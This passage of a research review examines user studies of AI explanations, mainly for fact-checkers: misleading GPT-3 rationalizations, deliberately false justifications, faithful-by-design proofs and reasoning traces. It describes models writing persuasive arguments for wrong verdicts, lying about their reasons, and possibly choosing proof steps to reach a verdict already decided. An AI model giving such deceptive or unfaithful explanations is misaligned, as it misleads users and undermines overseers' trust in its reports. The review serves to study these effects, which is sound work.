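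Explanations widened the difference between people's ratings of true and false headlines by 0.22 when the system's verdict was right, and reduced it by 0.50 when the verdict was wrong. If people always reacted this way, explanations would help them tell true headlines from false ones overall only if the system was right more than about 69% of the time (0.50 / 0.72). This is close to the 70% break-even point in Si and colleagues' data, although the two experiments measured different things and neither figure is precise.

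### The same experiment with trivia

An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (2024), discusses a second part of the experiment, in which 610 people rated trivia statements. Wrong verdicts influenced these participants even more than those who read headlines, but misleading explanations made no significant difference. The main text of the 2025 paper omits this result, which shows that the effect of misleading explanations does not extend to every kind of claim.

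Danry and colleagues suggest that people care less about trivia, so a bare verdict is enough to convince them. That would also explain why an explanation could add little. But Kim and colleagues also used trivia questions, and explanations did increase agreement in their study.

The trivia results also have a flaw. One of the paper's examples treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that it is painted bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are orange, so people who believed that explanation were right.

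### Whether misleading explanations persuade more than honest ones

The paper's best-known claim is that misleading explanations persuade people more than honest ones. On true headlines, people changed their rating by an average of 0.94 points after a wrong verdict with a misleading explanation, and by 0.54 after a right verdict with an honest one. On false headlines, they changed it by 0.68 and 0.39. (The published table labels these two sets of results "headlines" and "trivia", but their counts add up to the number of headline ratings and their values match the averages above, so the labels appear to be wrong.) Both differences are statistically significant, but the researchers had not preregistered the comparison (committed to it before collecting the data).

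Danry and colleagues suggest that misleading explanations may move people further because they are more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that people tend to be right to begin with, so wrong feedback moves them further even if it is no more persuasive. For example, someone who rates a true headline 4 on a scale from 1 (false) to 5 (true) can move only one point towards the right verdict but three points towards the wrong one.

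The published figures allow a rough estimate of people's average first ratings. People who saw honest explanations for true headlines changed their ratings by 0.54 points on average and ended at 3.77, so their average first rating cannot have been below 3.23. Those who saw misleading explanations changed theirs by 0.94 points and ended at 2.36, so their average first rating cannot have been above 3.30. Since the feedback was random, the first ratings should have been about the same in both groups, roughly 3.3. The same reasoning gives about 2.0 for false headlines.

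| Headline | Feedback | Room to move | Average movement | Share of the room used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Right, honest explanation | 1.7 | 0.54 | 31% |
| True | Wrong, misleading explanation | 2.3 | 0.94 | 41% |
| False | Right, honest explanation | 1.0 | 0.39 | 40% |
| False | Wrong, misleading explanation | 3.0 | 0.68 | 23% |

By this measure, misleading explanations were more persuasive on true headlines and less persuasive on false ones, so neither kind of explanation had a consistent advantage.

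Wrong verdicts also seem to have moved people further than right ones when they came without an explanation. If the verdict-only group started from similar ratings, a wrong verdict moved them almost twice as far as a right one on true headlines and somewhat further on false ones. The experiment is good evidence that a misleading explanation makes a wrong verdict more convincing, but it gives little reason to think misleading explanations are especially persuasive.

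### Logical validity

Danry and colleagues also classified each explanation as logically valid or invalid. A valid explanation would prove the verdict if it were true. For example, GPT-3's statement that Biden had never visited troops in Poland is valid but false. An invalid explanation for a false headline about Michelle Obama filing for divorce was a remark about Hillary Clinton's election campaign, which would prove nothing about the divorce even if it were true.

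Invalid misleading explanations were less persuasive than valid ones on false headlines (β = −0.35, p = 0.02), but validity made no clear difference on true headlines. Like the earlier coefficients, the −0.35 is relative to correct feedback. In a direct comparison of the misleading explanations, belief in false headlines was about 0.23 points lower after invalid ones than after valid ones. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that people agreed less often with explanations that contradicted themselves.

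This result is less certain than it appears. Danry and colleagues write that they analysed only the ratings of people who saw explanations, but the published table lists all 11,780 ratings, and its estimates match the averages for the two groups combined. The analysis may therefore have included both groups. If it did, about half of the ratings came from people who never saw an explanation, which could have hidden part of a real effect. Some of the difference could also come from the headlines themselves, since those with invalid explanations may already have been less believable. Only about 39% of the ratings in the explanation group were of false headlines, so the comparison probably involves about 11 headlines.

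The 2024 version adds another post hoc analysis, which is easier to interpret. The researchers asked GPT-4, a later model, to estimate how likely the public would be to think that each statement in an explanation supported the verdict. Misleading explanations with higher scores were more persuasive on both true and false headlines. GPT-4 also estimated how likely people were to think the statements were true, but these estimates were not significantly related to persuasiveness.

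Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to recognise invalid arguments. This would help with explanations like the one about the divorce, but not with valid arguments based on false statements. Readers need the facts or a source to catch those.

### Who resists a misleading explanation

People who did well on a cognitive reflection test, which consists of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, were not noticeably better protected against misleading explanations, although high scorers had been better at spotting false news in earlier research. The lack of statistical significance does not rule out a benefit, but the estimates are tiny. With a misleading explanation, someone who scored one standard deviation above average would be expected to rate a false headline just 0.05 points lower than an average scorer would, and a true headline about the same.

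Self-reported knowledge of a headline's topic did not protect people either. Those who reported knowing more were, if anything, more easily persuaded by misleading explanations that a false headline was true (β = 0.18, p = 0.02). Danry and colleagues suggest overconfidence as a reason. They did not test what people actually knew, so real expertise might still help. Sergeeva and colleagues also found no protective effect of self-reported medical knowledge, but very few of their participants were experts.

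Trust was more closely linked to the influence of verdicts than to that of explanations. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted the AI system more were more affected by its wrong verdicts, but adding an explanation had no greater effect on them than on others. In Sergeeva and colleagues' experiment, the average correlation between trust and movement towards the advice was about 0.30 for a bare verdict and 0.16 with a plausible explanation. Both experiments measured trust after people had used the system, so it is unclear whether trust led people to follow the advice or the reverse. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a person who sees only a verdict has little to go on except their opinion of the system, while someone who reads an argument can be persuaded by it without trusting the system.

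### Frequent errors

Half of the advice was wrong in the experiments by Sergeeva and colleagues and by Danry and colleagues. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* also used an even split, showing each participant four right and four wrong answers. This split gives experimenters plenty of wrong verdicts to study, but few people would keep using a fact-checker that was wrong half the time.

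Participants were not told which verdicts were wrong, but those who recognised several mistakes may have become more suspicious of the rest. If so, a system that is usually right would produce fewer misleading explanations, but each could do more damage. Participants also had little reason to be careful. Sergeeva and colleagues acknowledge that people might examine advice more closely if mistakes had consequences for them, as people did with the larger favour at the copying machine.

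### Rationalizations for right and wrong verdicts

The misleading explanations in Danry and colleagues' experiment were rationalizations. The researchers chose the verdict before GPT-3 wrote an argument for it, as Kim and colleagues did with ChatGPT, so the text could not be faithful.

The "honest" explanations were rationalizations too. GPT-3 wrote them in response to the same kind of prompt as the "deceptive" ones, but with the right verdict instead of the wrong one. The two labels therefore describe whether the verdict was right, not whether the explanation was faithful. Sergeeva and colleagues' plausible explanations have the same limitation, since ChatGPT argued for both sides.

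Some of the honest explanations were also flawed. The researchers classified several as logically invalid, including one that supported the headline about Biden visiting troops in Poland by stating only that he had been in Poland in March. Another called Jens Stoltenberg NATO's deputy secretary-general when he was its secretary-general.

The honest and misleading explanations were equally unfaithful, so comparing them cannot show how unfaithfulness affects people. The experiment does show that a model can make either verdict more believable by writing a reason for it afterwards.

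## Experiments that test whether faithfulness itself matters to users

Few experiments vary whether an explanation matches what the system actually did. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 21 user studies from 2015 to 2019 and found only two that manipulated fidelity, a common synonym for faithfulness. One was Eiband and colleagues' small trial of empty explanations. Later experiments have mostly measured trust or understanding, and rarely how often people accept wrong verdicts.

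### Influential words and random words

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, asked 327 people to act as a company's social media administrator and look for offensive tweets. Each person labelled 15 tweets unaided, then labelled the same tweets again with a classifier's labels beside them. The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time, depending on the group. (The last was a copy of the first, trained on reversed labels.)

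For each classifier, some people saw the four words that had most influenced the label highlighted, others saw four random words highlighted, and the rest saw no highlights. To check fidelity, the researchers deleted everything except the highlighted words and ran the classifier again. It gave the same label at least 97% of the time with the influential words and 72% to 77% of the time with the random ones. About half of the labels would match by chance, so even the random words carried some information about the classifier.

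The table gives average scores on a trust questionnaire, based on the 286 people whose answers were usable.

| Classifier accuracy | Influential words | Random words | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The classifier's accuracy affected trust most. With the 76% classifier, random highlights lowered trust, while faithful highlights, which marked influential words, left it unchanged. With the 97% classifier, both kinds lowered trust equally. Faithful highlights therefore did less harm than random ones only when the classifier was less accurate, and they never raised trust. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people expect a system to reason as they do and lose trust when its highlights look strange.

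The influential words probably also looked more sensible than random ones. In an offensive tweet, they would often be the insults, while a random word might be "the". The experiment had no highlights that looked sensible but had not influenced the label, so it cannot separate the effect of faithfulness from that of plausibility. Papenmeier and colleagues recommend testing such highlights, which are also the worrying case for fact-checkers built on language models.

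They also conclude that faithful explanations cannot trick people into trusting a bad classifier. The test was easy for users because the bad classifier was wrong about nearly every tweet and most people can recognise an insult. Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024) call this the assessability of the task. They expect explanations to raise trust mainly when users are unsure of the right answer, as people who consult a fact-checker usually are.

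### What people did with the labels

Participants had already labelled the tweets, so the researchers could see when a participant changed their mind. The next table shows how often participants switched to the classifier's label when their first label differed from it.

| Classifier accuracy | Highlights | Switched when the classifier was right | Switched when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
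| 97% | Influential words | 32% | 36% | −4 points |
| 97% | Random words | 19% | 17% | +2 points |
| 97% | None | 26% | 6% | +20 points |
| 76% | Influential words | 27% | 12% | +15 points |
| 76% | Random words | 19% | 13% | +6 points |
| 76% | None | 33% | 11% | +22 points |

This comes closest to measuring over-reliance at different levels of faithfulness. With the 97% classifier, people who saw faithful highlights switched from a correct label to a wrong one six times as often as people who saw no highlights, even though they reported less trust in the system.

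But that classifier made so few mistakes that each person had only about one chance to follow a wrong prediction. With roughly 32 people in each group, 36% is about 11 people and 6% is about two, a statistically significant difference. The 19-point difference between influential and random words is less certain, with a standard error of about 11 points by a rough calculation.

With the 76% accurate classifier, highlights made almost no difference to over-reliance. This estimate is steadier because the classifier made three or four mistakes in every set of 15. Random highlights seem to have made people more resistant to the classifier's labels, whether right or wrong. People who saw them adopted fewer right labels, and when they had first agreed with a wrong label, they dropped it more often (19% of the time, compared with 9% when influential words were highlighted and 5% with no highlights).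 At both levels of accuracy, people with no highlights were best at following the classifier only when it was right.

### Deliberately false justifications

*Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024) tested written reasons, which are closer to what a fact-checker's users see. The researchers asked 99 people to imagine being news reporters choosing headlines with help from AI assistants. The headlines came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 11 styles, some with reasons and some without. For two of the styles, the researchers told the model to give a false explanation of its choice.

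People first rated each response separately. The average rating was close to 4 out of 5, and trust did not differ significantly between styles (p = 0.60). When people then ranked groups of responses side by side, they placed the false explanations below the ordinary ones but above a response that gave no reasons and only assured the reader that the assistant had thought carefully.

Sharma and colleagues point out that people normally see one response at a time, so the separate ratings better reflect everyday use. Participants rated many responses in a row, which gave them more chances to compare than most users get, but they still rated the false explanations about as highly as the rest.

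The rankings do not show that people can detect unfaithfulness when they have something to compare, because nobody measured what had led the models to their headlines. Sharma and colleagues assumed that the ordinary explanations were accurate and acknowledge that this may be wrong. A model told to lie about its reasons may also give reasons that fit the headline badly, and readers could notice that without knowing anything about the model. The task is also limited as evidence about fact-checkers, because a headline is not right or wrong in the way a verdict is.

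### A fact-checker that computes its verdict from its explanation

In *ProoFVer* (Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos, 2021), the explanation determines the verdict, so researchers do not have to guess about faithfulness in the same way. The process has three steps. For example, the system might receive the claim "Oliver Twist is a short story by Charles Dickens" and find a sentence that calls the book a novel by Dickens.

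1. A language model works through the claim from left to right. It divides the claim into phrases and matches each one with a phrase from the evidence.
2. The model gives each pair a logical relation. The two phrases may mean the same thing, for example, or exclude each other, or have nothing to do with each other.
3. A fixed set of rules turns the sequence of relations into a verdict.

| Claim phrase | Evidence phrase | Relation | Verdict so far |
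|---|---|---|---|
| Oliver Twist | Oliver Twist | Same meaning | Supported |
| is a short story | is a novel | Cannot both be true | Refuted |
| by Charles Dickens | by Charles Dickens | Same meaning | Refuted |

The verdict starts as "supported". It stays the same if the claim phrase and evidence phrase in a pair have the same meaning, or if the evidence phrase implies the claim phrase, as "professional association football club" implies "soccer team". A contradiction changes "supported" to "refuted". An unrelated pair changes the verdict to "not enough information", and no later pair can change it back.

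The proof, which consists of these pairs and relations, accurately shows the last stage of the process. It does not show why the model chose those relations, and there is reason to think the model sometimes chose them to reach a particular verdict.

Aly, Strong and Vlachos (2023), in *QA-NatVer*, asked people to check the relations in proofs for 20 claims. They judged 63.4% of ProoFVer's relations correct, compared with 87.8% for the paper's own system, QA-NatVer, although ProoFVer's verdicts were almost 10 percentage points more accurate. ProoFVer also failed to recognise identical phrases as equivalent in about 16% of cases. Aly and colleagues suspect that it learned "shortcuts" from its training data, which its developers had built with automatic rules that favoured proofs ending in the right verdict. If so, the model may predict the verdict first and then choose relations that lead to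 it. The proof would still determine the final verdict, but it would not show why the model chose those relations.

QA-NatVer has a milder version of the same problem. It chooses among several possible proofs for each claim partly by using a language model's verdict on the whole claim. Without that step its accuracy falls from 64.0% to 60.3%, so the hidden verdict has some influence. *Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models* (Strong, Aly and Vlachos, 2024) describes a later system in which the model first writes a remark about each pair of phrases. If the remark indicates support, the system considers only relations that favour the claim, but the proof does not include the remark.

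These systems are still far more open than a model that reaches a verdict and then writes a paragraph to explain it. But "faithful by design" applies only to the step from proof to verdict, and a reader could easily think it covers the whole process.

### Predicting a verdict

Krishna and colleagues tested whether proofs help people understand ProoFVer by asking 15 researchers and data scientists to guess its verdicts on 60 claims. For half of their claims, each participant saw the proof, with the logical relations in plain English, and the evidence sentences it used. For the other half, they saw all five sentences the search had retrieved.

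| ProoFVer's verdict | Guessed correctly from the proof | Guessed correctly from the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 91.7% | 73.3% |
| Refuted | 86.7% | 70.0% |
| Not enough information | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| All | 81.67% | 69.44% |

The proofs helped when the verdict was "supported" or "refuted". They made little difference when it was "not enough information", because people often filled the gap with their own knowledge. Some of the benefit may have come from seeing fewer sentences, since the proofs included only the relevant ones.

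Aly and colleagues ran a similar test with six people and 20 claims on which QA-NatVer and ProoFVer had reached the same verdict. People guessed the verdict 90% of the time from QA-NatVer's proofs and 76.9% of the time from ProoFVer's. They also rated QA-NatVer's proofs as more plausible (4.61 out of 5, versus 4.16). In both systems the proof determines the verdict, so a difference in that kind of faithfulness cannot explain the result. The obvious explanation is that QA-NatVer's proofs contained fewer mistakes, which would make this an effect of soundness.

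### Why prediction is not judgment

Both tests asked people what the fact-checker had decided. Its users already know that, and need to work out whether the decision was right.

An explanation can make a verdict easy to guess without giving anyone a reason to doubt it. Any explanation that begins "This is false because" would score 100% on a test of whether readers can guess the verdict, including the misleading arguments that GPT-3 wrote for Danry and colleagues. ProoFVer's proofs come close to stating the verdict, since one of their plain-English relations is "Evidence span contradicts the claim span".

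People with the same score on a prediction test can have different acceptance gaps. Suppose two people correctly guess all 100 of a fact-checker's verdicts from its explanations, and 80 of those verdicts are right. One person accepts every verdict, for a gap of 0. The other accepts all 80 right verdicts but rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones after noticing a faulty step in each explanation, for a gap of 0.5.

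ProoFVer's proofs might well help people reject its mistakes. Krishna and colleagues print the proof for the claim that the television series *Psych* "is neither a drama nor comedy". The evidence calls it a comedy drama. ProoFVer correctly found that the evidence contradicted "neither a drama" and "nor comedy", but its rules treated the two contradictions as a double negative that cancelled out, so it returned the verdict "supported". It also accepted the claim that the song "Hot Right Now" "is mistakenly attributed" to DJ Fresh because the evidence said the song was his. A careful reader could catch either mistake from the proof alone.

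It is unknown whether faithful explanations would help people reject wrong verdicts. Some of the verdicts in Krishna and colleagues' test may have been wrong, but the published results do not separate them from the right ones, and nobody asked participants whether they agreed. The closest evidence is discouraging. In He and colleagues' experiment, the steps shown to people were the ones that determined the verdict, yet people who saw them accepted more wrong verdicts than people who did not. Aly and colleagues warn users of fact-checkers not to "confuse explainability with correctness".

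### Predicting decisions when the explanation does not give them away

A prediction test is more informative if people cannot get the answer directly from the explanation. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed such a test for 200 people, using abstract curves that nobody could have prior knowledge about. Each curve contained a hidden peak or valley among random bumps of a similar size. A simulated AI system put curves with the peak in class A and curves with the valley in class B.

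A heatmap marked the part of the curve that had supposedly decided the classification, but did not show which class the system had chosen. For some groups, the researchers moved the heatmap sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the hidden feature. The heatmaps otherwise looked the same, which makes this an unusually clean test of faithfulness.

Participants practised on 20 curves, learning the system's answer each time, and then predicted its answers for 20 more. Guessing would give 50%.

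| Heatmap on the hidden feature | Predicted correctly | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 people |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Less faithful heatmaps made people worse at predicting the system's answers. Reducing faithfulness from 100% to 70% had a clear effect, but the difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, and reducing it from 70% to 55% did no further measurable harm. Even fully faithful heatmaps did not ensure that people understood the system. Fewer than half of the people who saw them correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, and some of those who did described the wrong pattern when asked what the system was using.

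People's sense of understanding fell much less than their performance. With perfect heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the 70% and 55% groups, where people's predictions were close to guesswork, 40% and 37% still agreed. People's ratings of the explanations were related to how well they predicted only when the heatmaps were fully accurate. Users of a fact-checker might also feel they understand a system whose explanations have taught them almost nothing.

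Every group saw a heatmap, so the experiment cannot show whether the poor heatmaps misled people or just failed to help them. Because the simulated system was also never wrong, a faithful account of its process was always a correct account of the task, and participants never had to decide whether to reject an answer.

Baer and colleagues' review of earlier work shows that their control over faithfulness is unusual. In three previous experiments, incorrect explanations made people worse at identifying birds, recognising architectural styles or solving logic puzzles. But those explanations visibly failed to fit the picture or puzzle, so they were unsound whether or not they were faithful. Other researchers compared real methods of highlighting images and found no clear link between a method's faithfulness score and how well people did. That evidence is also weak, because the methods differed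 in appearance and complexity.

### Explanations of uncertainty

Another approach is to explain why a fact-checker is unsure. CLUE, which Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, produced the kind of uncertainty explanation that Greta Warren and colleagues later tested on users. It begins by calculating the model's uncertainty from the probabilities it gives to the three possible verdicts:

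*u* = −Σ *P*(verdict) × log *P*(verdict)

With probabilities of 95%, 4% and 1%, *u* is about 0.22 (using natural logarithms). With 50%, 40% and 10%, it is about 0.94, close to the maximum of 1.10.

CLUE then uses the model's attention weights to look for pairs of phrases that the model appears to have connected. A pair may link the claim with a piece of evidence or link two pieces of evidence. A second language model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. The fact-checking model receives the three most important pairs and writes its verdict, followed by an explanation of how those pairs affected its certainty. A second version of CLUE also steers the model's attention towards the chosen phrases as it writes.

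To test faithfulness, the researchers inserted random adjectives and adverbs into the claims and evidence. They then calculated the correlation between how much each inserted word changed *u* and whether the explanation mentioned that word. This correlation should be positive if the explanations are faithful.

The researchers ran this test on three models and two collections of claims. When they simply asked a model to explain its uncertainty, the correlation was always negative, between −0.03 and −0.13, which means the explanations tended to mention the words that mattered less. CLUE raised the correlation to between 0.005 and 0.089, and the version with steering raised it to between 0.020 and 0.102. CLUE's explanations were more faithful by this measure, but not very faithful, since a correlation of 0.10 accounts for only about 1% of the variation.

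Twelve people then ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims, one from the simple request and one from each version of CLUE. For overall quality, CLUE ranked first 68% of the time and the simple request 33%. The 68% appears to combine both versions of CLUE, which would together have ranked first 67% of the time if people had chosen at random. CLUE did somewhat better on other questions, such as helpfulness (73%) and avoiding redundancy (76%).

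People also slightly preferred the version without steering, although it was less faithful. Sun and colleagues suggest that steering made the text less natural by keeping the model close to the chosen phrases, some of which were fragments. The result shows that choosing explanations by popularity risks favoring less faithful ones.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the thesis that includes this work, treats utility as a third quality alongside faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation has utility if it helps people achieve their goals. The CLUE experiments measured the first two, and the researchers say that CLUE's effect on calibrated trust still needs testing. A later user study by Greta Warren and colleagues did not compare more and less faithful versions of the explanations.

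### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to vary the measured faithfulness of a fact-checker's explanations and record how often people accept its right and wrong verdicts. Baer and colleagues propose a step towards such an experiment. Researchers would vary whether the AI is right separately from whether its explanation is accurate.

Researchers could start with a fact-checker that sometimes relies on an irrelevant cue, such as the name of the politician who made the claim. They could remove the name and run the system again to find out which verdicts depended on it. Once they knew the cause of each verdict, they could write two explanations for it, one citing the evidence and one citing the politician's record.

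Comparing faithful explanations only with ones that always cite the evidence would repeat the problem with Papenmeier and colleagues' random words, because the faithful explanations would include some bad reasons and so be less plausible on average. Adding a third group that sees the same good and bad reasons, shuffled among the verdicts, could solve this. Its explanations would be as plausible overall as the faithful ones, but a bad reason would no longer indicate that the system had relied on the name.

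Suppose every participant sees eight right verdicts and eight wrong ones, and the fact-checker based two of the right ones and four of the wrong ones on the politician's name. Suppose also that participants accept 90% of verdicts when the explanation cites evidence and 50% when it cites the politician's record.

| Explanations | Verdicts credited to the politician's record | *a* | *b* | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
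| Faithful | 2 right, 4 wrong | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Same reasons, shuffled | 3 right, 3 wrong | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Always citing evidence | None | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The difference between the first two rows would measure the effect of faithfulness itself. The difference between the first and third would show what happens in practice when explanations start to reveal a system's bad reasons. A fourth group would see only the verdicts, to show whether any of the explanations were better than none.

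Even with this fairly strong reaction to bad reasons, faithfulness widens the gap by only 0.10. Reliably detecting that difference would take about 60 people per group if chance were the only source of variation, and considerably more in practice because people and claims differ. Papenmeier and colleagues had about 32 per group.

The experiment should also tell some participants which verdicts were right as they go along, so those who see faithful explanations can learn that verdicts based on the politician's record are often wrong. Some participants should have the evidence one click away, so they can check a claim when the stated reason looks poor.

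## Experiments with the reasoning that language models display

Many language models now write step-by-step reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Chatbots show users the trace or a summary of it, and a fact-checker built on such a model could do the same. Unlike the explanations in most earlier experiments, a trace comes before the answer and can influence it, so it has at least a chance of being faithful. A summary is less direct, because a model writes it from the finished trace.

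Showing reasoning also affects how people see a chatbot. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people discussed personal problems with a chatbot and found it less warm and engaging when it displayed no thinking. The study did not test whether the display helped people judge an answer.

### Whether readers can follow a trace

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a reasoning trace influenced later ones. They took traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for simple maths problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it.

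Eighty university graduates were shown a sentence from a reasoning trace, with four earlier sentences marked. They had to pick the one that influenced it. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Nobody scored above 48%, and people who took longer did no better. On half of the questions, most participants chose the same sentence, but that choice was right only 40% of the time.

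In one trace about a runner, the sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" influenced the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." Most readers would look instead for an earlier sentence containing the figure, but when that sentence was missing, the model could still read the figure in the problem.

This test is demanding because deleting a sentence may change what the model writes next without changing its answer. People who fail it might still understand the main reasons for a verdict. But Du and colleagues found that language models cannot reliably pick out the important steps by reading, and this result extends their finding to human readers.

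### Traces, summaries and arguments

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* compared several kinds of text that users might see alongside an answer. Five groups of 25 high-school graduates judged whether DeepSeek R1 had correctly answered eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Four of its answers were right and four were wrong. The first group saw only the answers, the second also saw the model's reasoning traces, and the third saw summaries of the traces. The fourth saw one-sided explanations, which gave reasons to think the answer was right, and the fifth saw two-sided explanations, which also gave reasons to think it might be wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

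The study's main measure is false trust, the share of wrong answers among those people judged correct. The gaps in the table are calculated from the published acceptance rates.

| Shown with the answer | Judged correct | False trust | Accepted when right (*a*) | Accepted when wrong (*b*) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 47.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.06 |
| Trace | 64.5% | 41.9% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.21 |
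| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 43.6% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.15 |
| One-sided explanation | 66.0% | 43.9% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.16 |
| Two-sided explanation | 57.3% | 40.9% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.21 |

The paper concludes that traces and one-sided explanations make people accept more answers, whether right or wrong, and that only two-sided explanations improve judgment. Its figures for traces do not fit that conclusion, because only one-sided explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so they widened the gap between the two rates as much as two-sided explanations did.

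The experiment had too few participants to establish any of these differences. A rough calculation that treats all judgments as independent gives a range of −0.04 to 0.34 for the improvement from traces, and almost the same range for two-sided explanations. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer one kind of text over another.

Participants also said whether each text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of one-sided explanations, 72% of two-sided ones, 64% of summaries and 57% of traces, which were the closest to a record of that process. But the one-sided explanations came from DeepSeek V3, a model that had played no part in answering the problems.

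Finding a trace helpful was also a poor sign that someone had judged the answer well. The published figures imply that people accepted 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones when they found the trace helpful, and 53% and 22% when they found it unhelpful. They rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion.

### Why false trust depends on the error rate

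With *p* as the share of the system's answers that are right,

false trust = (1 − *p*)·*b* / (*p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*b*)

The numerator counts the wrong answers that people accept, and the denominator counts all the answers they accept. False trust therefore falls when the system makes fewer mistakes, even if people are no better at spotting them. The next table keeps each group's *a* and *b* fixed and changes only *p*.

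| Users | False trust at *p* = 0.5 | At *p* = 0.8 | At *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw only the answer | 47.3% | 18.3% | 4.5% |
| Saw the trace | 41.9% | 15.3% | 3.7% |
| Saw a two-sided explanation | 40.9% | 14.8% | 3.5% |
| Accept everything | 50.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

Someone who accepts every answer from a system that is right 80% of the time has a false-trust rate of 20%. That is less than half the rate of the most careful group in the experiment, whose system was right only half the time.

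Comparisons between studies can therefore mislead. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people who read ChatGPT's explanations had a false-trust rate of about 17%, compared with 43.9% for one-sided explanations in this study. But ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims. At 50% accuracy, the same acceptance rates would give a false-trust rate of about 43%, so the two groups were almost equally likely to be misled.

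Even within one study, false trust doesn't count the right answers that people reject. Someone who accepts 10% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones would have a false trust score of 33% at *p* = 0.5. That is better than any group in the experiment, though the gap between the two acceptance rates is only 0.05.

### Missing steps and confident wording

Reasoning can also mislead by leaving something out. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in reasoning about moral questions to test which ones readers notice. Each of 800 people saw one picture of a social situation with a short description, a chain of reasoning and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Half of the verdicts matched the label in a published collection, and half contradicted it.

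OpenAI's GPT-4V wrote the original chains of reasoning, which the researchers checked for flaws. They left some chains unchanged and planted one error in each of the others by removing an important step, making one step contradict another, or adding a detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the description. They also varied the wording from hedged ("might", "perhaps") to confident ("definitely", "it is evident that").

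Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement with the verdict | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

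People missed about 60% of the omissions. Since 15.5% reported an error even when the reasoning was clean, removing a step raised the share who reported one by only 24 points, compared with more than 50 points for the other errors. Readers have to think of a missing step themselves, whereas they can see a contradiction in the text. Some participants may also have thought the missing step was too obvious to state.

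Omissions seem to be common in models' reasoning. When Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify unedited reasoning from six models, it found omissions in roughly 56% to 68% of the chains.

Confident wording made people less likely to report an error. They did so 41% of the time when the wording was confident, 47% when it was neutral and 50% when it was hedged. Agreement and trust barely changed, so a questionnaire about trust would not have revealed this effect.

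### Trust and agreement with the verdict

People tended to trust the system more when they agreed with it (a correlation of 0.82) and less when they reported an error (−0.45).

People trusted a system more when it reached the published verdict through flawed reasoning than when it contradicted that verdict through reasoning with no planted error. When the verdict matched the published label, average trust was 4.45 with clean reasoning and between 3.02 and 3.72 with flawed reasoning. Trust was only 1.97 when the verdict contradicted the label, even with clean reasoning. People also reported errors in 27% of the clean chains whose verdict contradicted the label, but in only 4% of those whose verdict matched it.

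Flawed reasoning still lowered trust among people who noticed the flaws. Among people who read flawed reasoning, average trust was 1.99 for those who reported an error and 3.12 for those who did not. The second figure is close to the 3.23 average for clean reasoning, so unnoticed errors barely lowered trust.

People can reasonably distrust a system whose moral judgments seem wrong. Readers usually have their own view of a moral question, but they may have none about how many libraries a town has closed. Agreement with the system probably matters less for such obscure claims and more for political claims on which people have already taken sides. The experiment also asked people directly whether there was an error, so ordinary readers may miss more errors than the participants did.

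The planted errors made the reasoning less sound, but Park and colleagues did not vary whether it was faithful. They assigned the verdicts themselves, so they did not test even the chains without planted errors as accounts of how a model reached its decision.

### The layout of the reasoning

Some layouts make errors easier to find. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 people checked solutions to school maths problems. Most of the solutions contained a planted error. People were correct 73.5% of the time with ordinary text and 85.6% with an interactive diagram of the same steps. They were also slightly faster with the diagram.

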